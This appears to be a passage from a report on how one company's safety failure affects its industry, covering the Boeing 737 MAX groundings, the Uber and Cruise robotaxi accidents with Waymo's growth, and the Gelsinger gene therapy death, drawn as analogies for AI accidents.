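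Boeing first proposed small repairs. The day after the second crash, it announced that MCAS would compare two sensors, act less often and push less hard. Katz, Jasper and Johnsson (2019) reported in *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade* that the company expected to deliver the changes within weeks. The MAX took 20 months to return to the air in the United States, because regulators no longer trusted the original approval. They re-examined the whole flight control system and also demanded changes to the wiring, the flight computers and pilot training.

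### The grounding and its cost

No regulator had grounded the MAX after the first crash. After the second, China grounded it first, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, India and the European Union joined them on 12 March, while Boeing and the FAA still said they had confidence in the aircraft. The United States grounded it on 13 March, among the last countries to do so. Other regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft, and an analyst quoted by Katz and colleagues called their earlier groundings "almost a rebellion against the FAA".

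The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, and Canada and Europe followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, almost four years after the crash, though poor trade relations with the United States may have prolonged the delay. The MAX grounding was unusually long, but the FAA had grounded commercial aircraft before, including the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 for about five weeks in 1979 and Boeing's 787 for about three months in 2013. Divakaruni and Navarro mistakenly write that no commercial aircraft had ever been barred from service before the MAX.

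Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that the grounding cost Boeing $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, and up to $60 billion more from 1,200 cancelled orders. The second figure is much less certain because many of the cancellations came in 2020, when air travel had collapsed in the COVID-19 pandemic and airlines were trying to avoid paying for any new aircraft.

Even the $21 billion is more than Boeing would have spent on a new aircraft. According to Divakaruni and Navarro, a new design would have cost an estimated $10–12 billion, and Boeing expected the MAX to cost 10–15% of that. This comparison is slightly unfair to Boeing, which modified the old 737 mainly to save time. A new design would have taken years longer, and customers would have bought Airbus jets in the meantime. But Boeing could have saved most of that time and still avoided the crashes with a second sensor,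 a truthful handbook and some simulator training, which would have cost a tiny fraction of $21 billion. Skimping on safety work delayed Boeing itself longer than the work would have.

### Airbus gained, but could not fill the gap

Boeing and Airbus delivered almost the same number of jets in 2018. The table shows how many passenger and cargo jets each company reported delivering in selected years.

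| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 1,606 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 1,243 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 723 |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 1,263 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 1,114 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 1,393 |

Airbus delivered 63 more aircraft in 2019 than in 2018, while Boeing delivered 426 fewer. Airbus made up only about a seventh of Boeing's shortfall, and the two companies' combined deliveries fell by 23%. Airbus's factories were already busy with orders from years before and could not expand quickly, so an airline that cancelled a MAX would often have had to wait years for an Airbus. Some of Boeing's shortfall was only temporary, because Boeing kept building the MAX at a reduced rate until January 2020 and parked about 400 finished aircraft to deliver later.

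Orders shifted more quickly than deliveries. In 2019 Boeing's customers cancelled or converted more orders than they placed, while Airbus won 768 orders after cancellations. Boeing's shares ended 2019 about where they had started, while shares in large American companies gained 29% on average and Airbus's gained more than 50%. Airbus led in orders until 2025, when Boeing won more for the first time since 2018, helped by trade deals in which foreign governments promised purchases from American companies. Boeing's shares recovered less well, and at the end of 2025 they were still worth about half their price before the Ethiopian crash.

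People kept flying after the crashes. The total distance passengers flew grew by 4.2% in 2019, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. This was well below the 7.3% growth of 2018, but IATA mainly blamed a weaker world economy. The grounded jets made up less than 2% of the world's airliners. Aircraft also flew fuller than in any earlier year, which would be surprising if the crashes had scared many passengers away.

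US passengers paid slightly more when the MAX was grounded. Divakaruni and Navarro compared fares before and after the grounding on routes that had relied on the MAX to different degrees. Southwest, which had operated two thirds of US MAX flights, raised its fares on the affected routes by 1.7%, or about $4. It had few spare aircraft, so the grounding left it short of seats. American Airlines and United had more aircraft in reserve, and their fares rose only by about as much as their running costs.

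After early 2020, the effects of the crashes cannot be cleanly separated from those of the pandemic. Airlines would have needed few new aircraft that year even if the MAX had been flying, and later shortages of engines and parts slowed both manufacturers. The low total for 2025 therefore does not measure the crashes' effect. The 2019 figures are a better measure, and they show that aircraft deliveries fell sharply with little effect on air travel.

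### Measuring a crash through share prices

Investors try to judge the cost of a crash immediately, so share prices are a useful record of who they expect to lose and gain. Researchers usually use a share's past relationship with the whole market to estimate the return investors could have expected without the crash.

Over the two trading days after the Ethiopian crash, Boeing's shares fell by 11%, while the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose by about 1.8%. If Boeing's shares normally rise by 1.1% when the American market rises by 1%, they should have risen by 1.1 × 1.8%, or about 2%, without the crash. The difference between the actual and expected returns, called the abnormal return, is −11% − 2% = −13%. Boeing had been worth about $239 billion, so by this estimate the crash cost its shareholders about $31 billion. Katz and colleagues put the simple fall in market value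 at almost $27 billion, which leaves out the gain that shareholders missed.

The estimate measures what investors expected in March 2019, when Boeing was promising a repair within weeks. They could not have known how long the grounding would last. Any other news about Boeing on those two days would also have affected the result, which is why researchers prefer to average over many crashes.

Mood affects share prices too. *Sentiment and stock prices* (Kaplanski and Levy, 2010) found that the whole stock market lost an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, compared with an estimated economic loss of no more than $1 billion. Prices began to recover within two days. A first-day fall may therefore overstate investors' doubts about a company's future.

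### Do passengers switch airlines or stay at home?

Most of the older event studies concern airlines rather than manufacturers. They test whether unsafe airlines lose enough in the market to make safety worth paying for. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) pointed out that airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but not against losing passengers. They compared the number of passengers after crashes with the number they would have expected. Before 1978, when the American government still controlled fares and routes, crashes had little or no effect on demand. For later crashes, they found weak evidence that demand fell.

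Shares of airlines that had a crash fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss in Borenstein and Zimmerman's study as $4.5 million. They put the lost demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or roughly $40 million for an average-sized airline. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves very little when a seat is empty, so most of the lost revenue should be lost profit. The demand figure is probably less reliable, since Borenstein and Zimmerman were themselves cautious about it. Either way, the loss was far smaller than the cost of a crash to society.

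Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault but hardly reacted to other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to a damaged reputation. In *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues describe the penalties in this and another early study as modest. In their own sample of 610 incidents between 1995 and 2019, the volatility of airlines' share prices rose after an incident but returned to normal within sixty days.

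Neither early study settles what happens to rivals, which matters more for an industry as a whole. If frightened passengers move to another airline, the industry loses nothing overall. If they stop flying, every airline suffers. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two reactions by looking at the airlines that had not crashed. A rival that flew the same routes as the crashed airline could pick up its passengers, but an airline on the other side of the country could not. They fitted an equation of this form to the rivals' share prices:

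rival's abnormal return = a + b × (overlap with the crashed airline's routes)

If passengers switch airlines, rivals with more overlap do better, so b is positive. If passengers avoid flying, even rivals with no overlap lose, so a is negative. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both. *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash* (Spruit, 2016), a master's thesis that tabulates the earlier research, reports that they used 22 crashes and that the crashed airlines lost an average of 1.17% on the first day and 2.67% over the first three. Twenty-two crashes is a small sample for separating two opposing effects.

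The number of deaths seems to determine which effect is larger. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals gained after small accidents and lost after large ones. In Spruit's table, which covers 113 crashes, rivals had gained 1.25% after 25 trading days when fewer than ten people died, but had lost about 1% by the day after the crash when more than 100 died.

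By that pattern, rivals should have suffered after both MAX crashes, and airlines may have. Witting (2020) studied the share prices of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines after the crashes and found negative reactions among airlines and manufacturers. Boeing's own losses may account for much of the result for manufacturers. BusinessDay reported that Airbus shares reached a record high on 12 March 2019. By then much of the world had singled out the 737 MAX, so investors had little reason to fear for Airbus.

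The same thing happened on a smaller scale in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a MAX in mid-flight over Oregon, though nobody died. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) estimated abnormal returns of −5.95% for Boeing and +4.35% for Airbus from the day before the accident to the day after it. Given the companies' sizes, Airbus's gain was worth more than half of Boeing's loss.

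Cró and colleagues repeated the calculation for seven other events in the first half of 2024, including an official report on the missing panel. Boeing lost an average of 3.69%, Airbus gained 2.11%, and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer gained 2.50%. Airlines as a group showed no clear reaction, but those with many Boeing aircraft lost value. Four of the eight events happened within 11 days in March, so some of the same price movements count more than once. The researchers adjusted their statistical tests for this, but the averages still contain less independent evidence than eight separate events would provide. Even so, investors clearly expected Boeing's failures to help its competitors.

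### Tighter rules and late aircraft

Share prices are a weaker measure of the slow changes that follow an accident. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about software like MCAS that can take control of an aircraft, and the FAA must approve the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf. The law also forbids managers from pressuring those employees. These rules apply to every American manufacturer. European regulators, who had accepted many of the FAA's conclusions, began checking Boeing's designs more closely themselves.

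One part of the law stopped the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for warning the crew of faults. By then, Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. Congress granted them an exemption just as the deadline passed, on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Lawmakers who had demanded stricter rules were willing to relax one when it threatened a major manufacturer.

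The two versions were still delayed despite the exemption. Airlines had expected the first deliveries around 2019 and 2020. The engines' anti-icing system could overheat and damage the engine casing, and Boeing had asked the FAA to approve the MAX 7 before it had a permanent fix. Boeing withdrew that request after the panel blew off in January 2024, so the accident directly delayed another model. At the start of 2026, the FAA had approved neither version, and Boeing hoped for approval that year.

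Boeing's largest new jet, the 777X, has fallen further behind. The company first planned to deliver it in 2020 and in October 2025 postponed delivery to 2027. Stricter checks account for some of the delay. In 2021 the FAA refused to let the aircraft move to the next stage of testing because it was not satisfied with Boeing's data and design. But engine problems had already delayed the first flight to January 2020. The pandemic then reduced demand for big aircraft, and in 2024 Boeing found cracks in the parts that attach the engines. Without the MAX crashes, the 777X would probably still have been years late, though perhaps by less than seven years.

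Boeing also gave up a completely new mid-sized jet that might have been more important than any of these. It had been close to launching the jet before the Ethiopian crash. In January 2020 its new chief executive ordered the project to start over, and in 2022 he said that Boeing would not introduce a new design until the middle of the 2030s. He argued that engines were not yet good enough to justify one. Boeing also had far more debt than before the grounding, and its engineers were busy with repairs and certification. Of the crashes' effects, the loss of this jet most resembles a slowdown in AI capability progress, because it affected what Boeing could build next as well as when it could sell its existing aircraft.

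After the 2024 accident, investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and also limited Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month. The limit probably made little difference for over a year, since Boeing was building fewer than that anyway. It had slowed the assembly line to correct its work, and then its machinists went on strike for seven weeks. Boeing reached 38 a month only in the spring of 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October, and Boeing planned to ask for 47 during 2026.

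The FAA has also begun to trust Boeing with more of its own checks again. It took over the final inspection of every new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing do these inspections in alternate weeks.

### The companies that had not failed

Outside Boeing, the delays mostly affected its customers. Southwest flies only 737s, so buying from Airbus would have meant retraining its pilots and mechanics. It had planned to receive 79 MAX jets in 2024 but received about 20. Cró and colleagues note that Ryanair, which also relies on the 737, had to postpone nearly a third of its deliveries. Emirates and Lufthansa have waited years for the 777X.

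Suppliers also suffered. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the body of the 737 but had no part in designing MCAS, announced 2,800 layoffs when Boeing stopped production in January 2020. The loss of trained workers later made it harder to increase production again.

Other manufacturers were less affected. Gulfstream, which makes business jets, expected approval for its G700 in 2022 and received it in March 2024. Its parent company told investors that the FAA had asked for more checks of the aircraft's software. The MAX crashes probably made the agency more cautious, but new aircraft are often late, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the crashes caused.

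Airbus launched the A321XLR, a long-range jet in its A320 family, only three months after the Ethiopian crash. It entered service in November 2024, about a year late, after European regulators demanded better fire protection for a new fuel tank. The regulators might have been less strict before the MAX crashes, but an unusual tank beneath the passengers would have worried them anyway. The A321XLR took part of the market that Boeing's abandoned jet would have served.

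Boeing's difficulties also gave Airbus less reason to develop a completely new design quickly. Airbus expects to replace the A320 family in the second half of the 2030s. At the start of 2026, neither company had launched a successor to its best-selling jet.

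## Driverless cars after the Uber and Cruise accidents

Driverless cars run on AI, so their accidents are closer to the failures that AI developers fear than nuclear meltdowns or plane crashes are. A car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and one belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), badly injured another in October 2023. Both companies later gave up developing robotaxis (driverless taxis). Their rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went on to run the largest robotaxi service in the United States. If one company's failure slows a whole industry, Waymo's growth should show some sign of it.

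### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. METRO Magazine reported that Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was in control.

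The employee had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, a small saving compared with the consequences of the crash. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), a manager had emailed executives an 890-word warning about safety days before the crash.

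Uber stopped testing in all four of its test cities the day after the accident (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). Arizona's governor then suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber did not return to public roads for nine months. When it did, in December 2018, it drove only in Pittsburgh, at low speeds and with two employees in each car.

In December 2020 Uber handed its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up in the same field. Torossian, a public relations consultant, writes that Aurora took on about 1,200 employees, and that Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with about 26% of its shares. Uber had reasons to sell besides the crash, which he presents as a burden it was glad to be rid of. A month before the crash, it had given Waymo shares worth $245 million to settle a lawsuit over stolen trade secrets, according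 to Everything-PR. Uber had also never made an annual profit from its operations, and in 2020 it lost much of its taxi business to the pandemic.

Uber's self-driving unit still attracted investors after the crash. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and the investment company SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in it, valuing it at $7.25 billion. The accident clearly caused the nine-month halt, but its role in the unit's later sale is much less certain.

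### Uber's rivals paused briefly or carried on

Toyota and nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the parts maker Aptiv, suspended their road tests within days of the Tempe crash. Carrier Management (2018) quoted an analyst who thought that spring's accidents had prompted some in the industry to slow down. If so, the slowdown was brief. Nine days after the crash, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars for its service. By May, Aptiv and the taxi company Lyft were offering rides in self-driving cars in Las Vegas, with employees behind the wheel.

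Investors kept funding driverless cars after the Uber accident. SoftBank agreed in May 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and Honda committed another $2.75 billion that October. California requires companies to report their test mileage, and the total there rose from about half a million miles in the year to November 2017 to about two million in the following year. It fell in 2020, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) links that year's gaps in San Francisco testing to pandemic restrictions.

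Caution may have had slower effects that these figures don't show. Waymo opened its taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018 but usually kept an employee behind the wheel, and it did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. The Tempe crash may have made Waymo more careful, or its software may not have been ready. A bill in Congress that would have allowed many more cars without steering wheels also failed in 2018, although several senators had objected to it before the crash. The NTSB asked federal regulators to require every company to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, but the regulators kept these plans voluntary.

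### Cruise's collision and its dealings with regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so moved the car out of traffic.

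The human driver of the other car fled, and without him Cruise's car would not have hit anyone. But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) argues that Cruise's software should have done better both before and after the impact. The software had data on the movements of the pedestrian and the other car but did not recognise that they were about to collide. After the impact, several sensors indicated that the pedestrian was under the robotaxi, but it moved off before Cruise's remote staff had time to assess the situation.

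Cruise made matters worse by failing to tell regulators about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency. According to Luu's published notes on the later investigation, Cruise's staff admitted they had not explained the dragging. They said they had played the full video at their meetings with officials, but that internet problems may have interfered at all but one.

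On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that the company's staff had not deliberately hidden the dragging. But it called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", as EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* reported. Cruise later admitted that its written report to federal regulators had left out the dragging.

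In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and 24% of its workforce. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) puts the settlement with the injured woman at roughly $10 million. Cruise also paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over the false report. GM, which had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, could easily have afforded these payments.

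The lost time did Cruise far more damage. Cruise resumed some driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but it never restored its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition. Much of that competition came from Waymo, which had been expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road. The accident and its aftermath therefore contributed to the reasons GM gave, although GM did not cite the accident itself.

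GM might still have left eventually. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in October 2022, though it had had no comparable accident. Carmakers were losing patience with a business that cost billions of dollars and earned almost nothing.

Uber resumed testing on public roads about nine months after one of its cars killed someone, but Cruise never recovered from an accident that its victim survived. Cruise's dealings with regulators probably explain part of the difference, since a regulator that distrusts a company's reports has little basis for letting it resume. But Cruise was also running a commercial driverless service, so it had more to lose. The dragging would probably have led to a suspension even if Cruise had fully disclosed it. The DMV had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a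 fire engine.

### Waymo's growth shows no break

Waymo occasionally announces how many rides it provides, and its fleet-wide recalls show roughly how many cars it has. The table lists these figures with the number of metropolitan areas where the public could use the service.

| Date | Rides per week | Cars | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 10,000 | not published | 2 |
| May–June 2024 | 50,000 | 672 | 3 |
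| April–May 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | about 3,000 | 6 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | 4,488 | 15 |

Waymo's rides grew about fivefold in the year that included Cruise's accident, and fivefold again the year after. That is about 14% a month, so a delay of a month or two might not show up in the rounded figures Waymo announces. A six-month delay would show up, unless Waymo would otherwise have grown even faster.

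Cruise's failure caused Waymo some trouble. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo car, and California's utilities commission suspended Waymo's request to expand. But the commission approved the expansion on 1 March, five months after Cruise's accident.

Growth has since slowed. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. His earlier analysis had found growth slowing in the first quarter of 2026. Cruise's accident is an unlikely cause, because it happened more than two years before that quarter and fivefold annual growth could not have lasted much longer anyway.

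### Waymo's own failures

Waymo has had safety failures too. In December 2025 it recalled 2,895 cars because they might drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished updating the software, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. That spring Waymo recalled its whole fleet after an empty car drove into a flooded road in Texas.

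Freeway driving caused the most disruption. On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) recounts. Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled the fleet again and began returning to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California until the company could show it had fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too.

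By the end of the month, Waymo had announced two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's only remedy for the closed lanes was still to stay off freeways. A software update had seemed to solve the problem in July, so regulators now have good reason to doubt the next one.

According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's California rides fell from 330,400 per week in April to an average of about 288,000 per week in July and August. If the summer pause caused the whole drop, it reduced Waymo's rides in the state by about 13%. Rides then rose to about 357,000 per week in September. Collisions per mile fell that quarter to the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

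The DMV treated Waymo more gently than Cruise partly because the agency's powers had changed. Rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's service for safety reasons, and Waymo kept serving ordinary streets throughout the freeway ban. A regulator that can impose such a limited penalty can act sooner and do less damage to the company.

### Fear rose after Tempe but not after Cruise

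The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys US drivers about self-driving cars. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share afraid to ride in one fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose to 73% in April 2018, weeks after the Uber crash in Tempe. A Tesla driver had also died in March while using the company's driver-assistance system, so the Uber crash was not the only cause. A year later AAA still found 71% afraid, though 55% expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029 (Insurance Journal, 2019).

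Surveys show no similar effect from Cruise's accident. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reported that fear had already risen from 55% to 68% by early 2023, months before the accident. It was 66% in early 2024, soon after the accident, and 61% in January 2025. These later surveys let people say they were unsure, so their results are not directly comparable with those from 2018.

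Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of Americans still said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Of those who had tried it, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of this difference must be because people who like the idea are more willing to try it.

In San Francisco, where Cruise's accident happened and Waymo's cars are now common, 42% of voters call self-driving cars a good thing and 18% react negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Waymo needs only a small minority of the population to fill its cars, so unfavorable national polls do it little harm unless politicians act on them.

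### Money, mileage and the lack of spillover studies

Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, a year after Cruise's accident, and $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. Other companies had more difficulty. In January 2024 Aptiv said it would stop funding Motional, which had taken over nuTonomy's work. Motional later cut jobs and postponed its robotaxi service. Aptiv wanted to limit its spending, and it is unclear whether Cruise's troubles influenced the decision. Hyundai, Motional's other owner, put in more money.

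Test mileage in California halved, from about 9 million miles in the year to November 2023 to about 4.5 million the following year. Some of the drop came from Cruise's absence rather than an industry-wide slowdown. Waymo had also moved much of its driving into commercial service, which the state does not count as testing.

No study seems to have estimated how either accident affected rivals' technical progress. The closest is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which compared reports of driverless-car incidents in the six months before and after 17 events. After the Uber accident in Tempe, the measure fell by 0.68 standard deviations, but with a p-value of 0.705 the change could easily have been chance. Incident reports are also a poor measure of the effect on rivals, because they can fall when companies drive more safely or simply drive less.

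A better estimate comes from ordinary cars. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research on Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, which found that damage to the reputation of other German carmakers cost them the equivalent of 34.6% of a year's US sales. Sales to customers leaving Volkswagen reduced their net loss to 23.5%. Innocent companies can therefore suffer badly from a rival's deception, but Waymo's ride figures show no loss on that scale after the Cruise accident.

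### A stronger leader and a thinner field

These failures may have removed the weaker companies and left the field intact. Uber was certainly one of the weaker ones. Days after the Tempe crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's cars were struggling to travel 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies tested under different conditions, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

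Much of Uber's expertise also survived. Its engineers moved to Aurora, which now plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have entered the robotaxi business, and Waymo has expanded from two metropolitan areas to 15 since the spring before Cruise's accident.

The accidents may instead have delayed everyone through caution, lost capital and local resistance. Cruise is the best evidence for lost capital, because GM had planned to keep spending heavily and no other traditional American carmaker replaced GM's investment. Waymo also had less reason to hurry with Cruise gone. Similarly, Airbus gained customers from Boeing's failure after the 737 MAX crashes but faced less pressure to improve.

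Local resistance is weaker evidence of a safety backlash, because much of it concerns jobs. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City after drivers' groups objected that they would threaten jobs and safety, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). The city has also kept Waymo out, which Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026) attributes to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. About 85% of respondents to a national survey expected driverless cars to destroy jobs, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). A perfect safety record would not have removed the objection about jobs, though accidents give those who raise it another argument.

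The first reading better fits the best available driverless service. Waymo was already ahead of Uber in 2018 and of Cruise in 2023, and neither accident visibly slowed it. The second reading is more accurate about the number of companies able to challenge Waymo. Having fewer challengers makes the industry more fragile, because a serious accident at Waymo would now stop most of the country's robotaxis, and no American rival is close to replacing them.

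## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Waymo kept growing after accidents at rival companies, but Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 disrupted gene therapy research even at institutions that had played no part in it. According to many accounts, it set the whole field back a decade.

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting DNA into a patient's cells, often to make up for a defective gene. A carrier, called a vector, takes the DNA into the cells. The vector is usually a virus with some of its own genes removed. Vectors caused the field's two early disasters.

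### The trial in Pennsylvania

In the late 1990s James Wilson's Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania tested a treatment for OTC deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The vector was an adenovirus, from a family of viruses that often cause colds. The trial was meant to test safety, not to cure anyone. According to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*, six groups of three or four people received increasing doses, and the last dose was 300 times the first.

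Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of the disorder and controlled it with diet and medication. In September 1999 he received the highest dose, through an artery leading to his liver. About 18 hours later he showed jaundice and an altered mental state, which none of the first 17 volunteers had, according to the clinical report, *Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (2003). His immune system had reacted severely to the virus. Several organs failed, and he died four days after the treatment. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes that another volunteer survived the same dose.

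The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that there had been earlier warnings. The trial's rules required it to stop after a single serious reaction. In a formal notice to Wilson, the FDA (2002) listed such reactions at each of the three highest doses. It alleged that he had failed to stop the trial after two volunteers showed signs of liver damage, had enrolled people who did not qualify, and had told an ethics board that there were no significant toxic effects. The consent form did not mention that three monkeys had developed a dangerous clotting disorder after receiving this vector or similar ones.

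Wilson owned shares in the company developing the therapy but denied that money had influenced the study, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. In 2005 the university paid $517,496 to settle the government's claims, and Wilson accepted a five-year ban on sponsoring FDA-regulated trials. Neither admitted wrongdoing, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005). The death ended all of the institute's human research, while obeying the stopping rule would have delayed one trial.

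### Holds on trials that had not failed

The institute halted the OTC trial immediately after Gelsinger's death. On 21 January 2000 the FDA put all eight of the institute's applications for human trials on hold. The FDA (2000) wrote that poor oversight of one trial raised "substantial concerns" about the others. It would not let the other trials continue until the institute had checked them and produced a plan for monitoring them, though it had not established that they had the same faults. By that summer the university had decided that the institute would do only laboratory and animal research, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA*.

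The FDA also began inspecting gene therapy researchers at other institutions. In February 2000 it put four studies at a Boston hospital on hold. Seachrist reported that a March inspection there found problems, including patients who should not have qualified for the studies. These studies used DNA without a virus, so they did not use the vector that had killed Gelsinger.

The death affected even researchers with no trial under way. Smaglik's *Gene Therapy Death May Delay New Trials* described a team that hoped to test another method without viruses the following year and no longer knew whether regulators would approve it. Cancer researchers faced more direct questions because many used adenoviruses. Reid, Warren and Kirn's *Intravascular adenoviral agents in cancer patients* (2002) reported that the death had raised serious concerns about putting these viruses into patients' blood vessels.

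Gelsinger's death affected other gene therapy researchers, much as the Three Mile Island accident led regulators to require refits at other companies' reactors. These researchers had no successful service like Waymo's to show that their methods were safe.

### Leukaemia in the French trial

In 2000 doctors in France reported the field's first clear success, in children with SCID-X1, a disorder that leaves them with almost no working immune system. The doctors took stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. A retrovirus inserts its DNA into a cell's chromosomes, so the repair can last as the cells divide.

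The same property caused cancer in two of the first ten children. The DNA landed near a gene called LMO2 and switched it on abnormally, and by the end of 2002 both had a leukaemia-like illness. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* puts the eventual number of cases in trials for this disorder at five among 20 patients, and one of the five died.

In January 2003 the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, although the failure had happened in France. It eased the ban that April, after its advisers discussed safeguards, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The hold was short and much narrower than a moratorium on gene therapy. The treatment had helped children with a life-threatening disease, and the main alternative, a transplant from an imperfectly matched donor, was dangerous too.

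### Did the field lose a decade?

Gene therapy trials became less frequent after Gelsinger's death but did not stop, according to the yearly counts of trials begun or approved in *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004). PLOS Blogs' *Gene Therapy Update* (2019), in contrast, says that his death "halted the fledgling field".

| Year | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
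|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trials | 79 | 64 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 76 | 53 |

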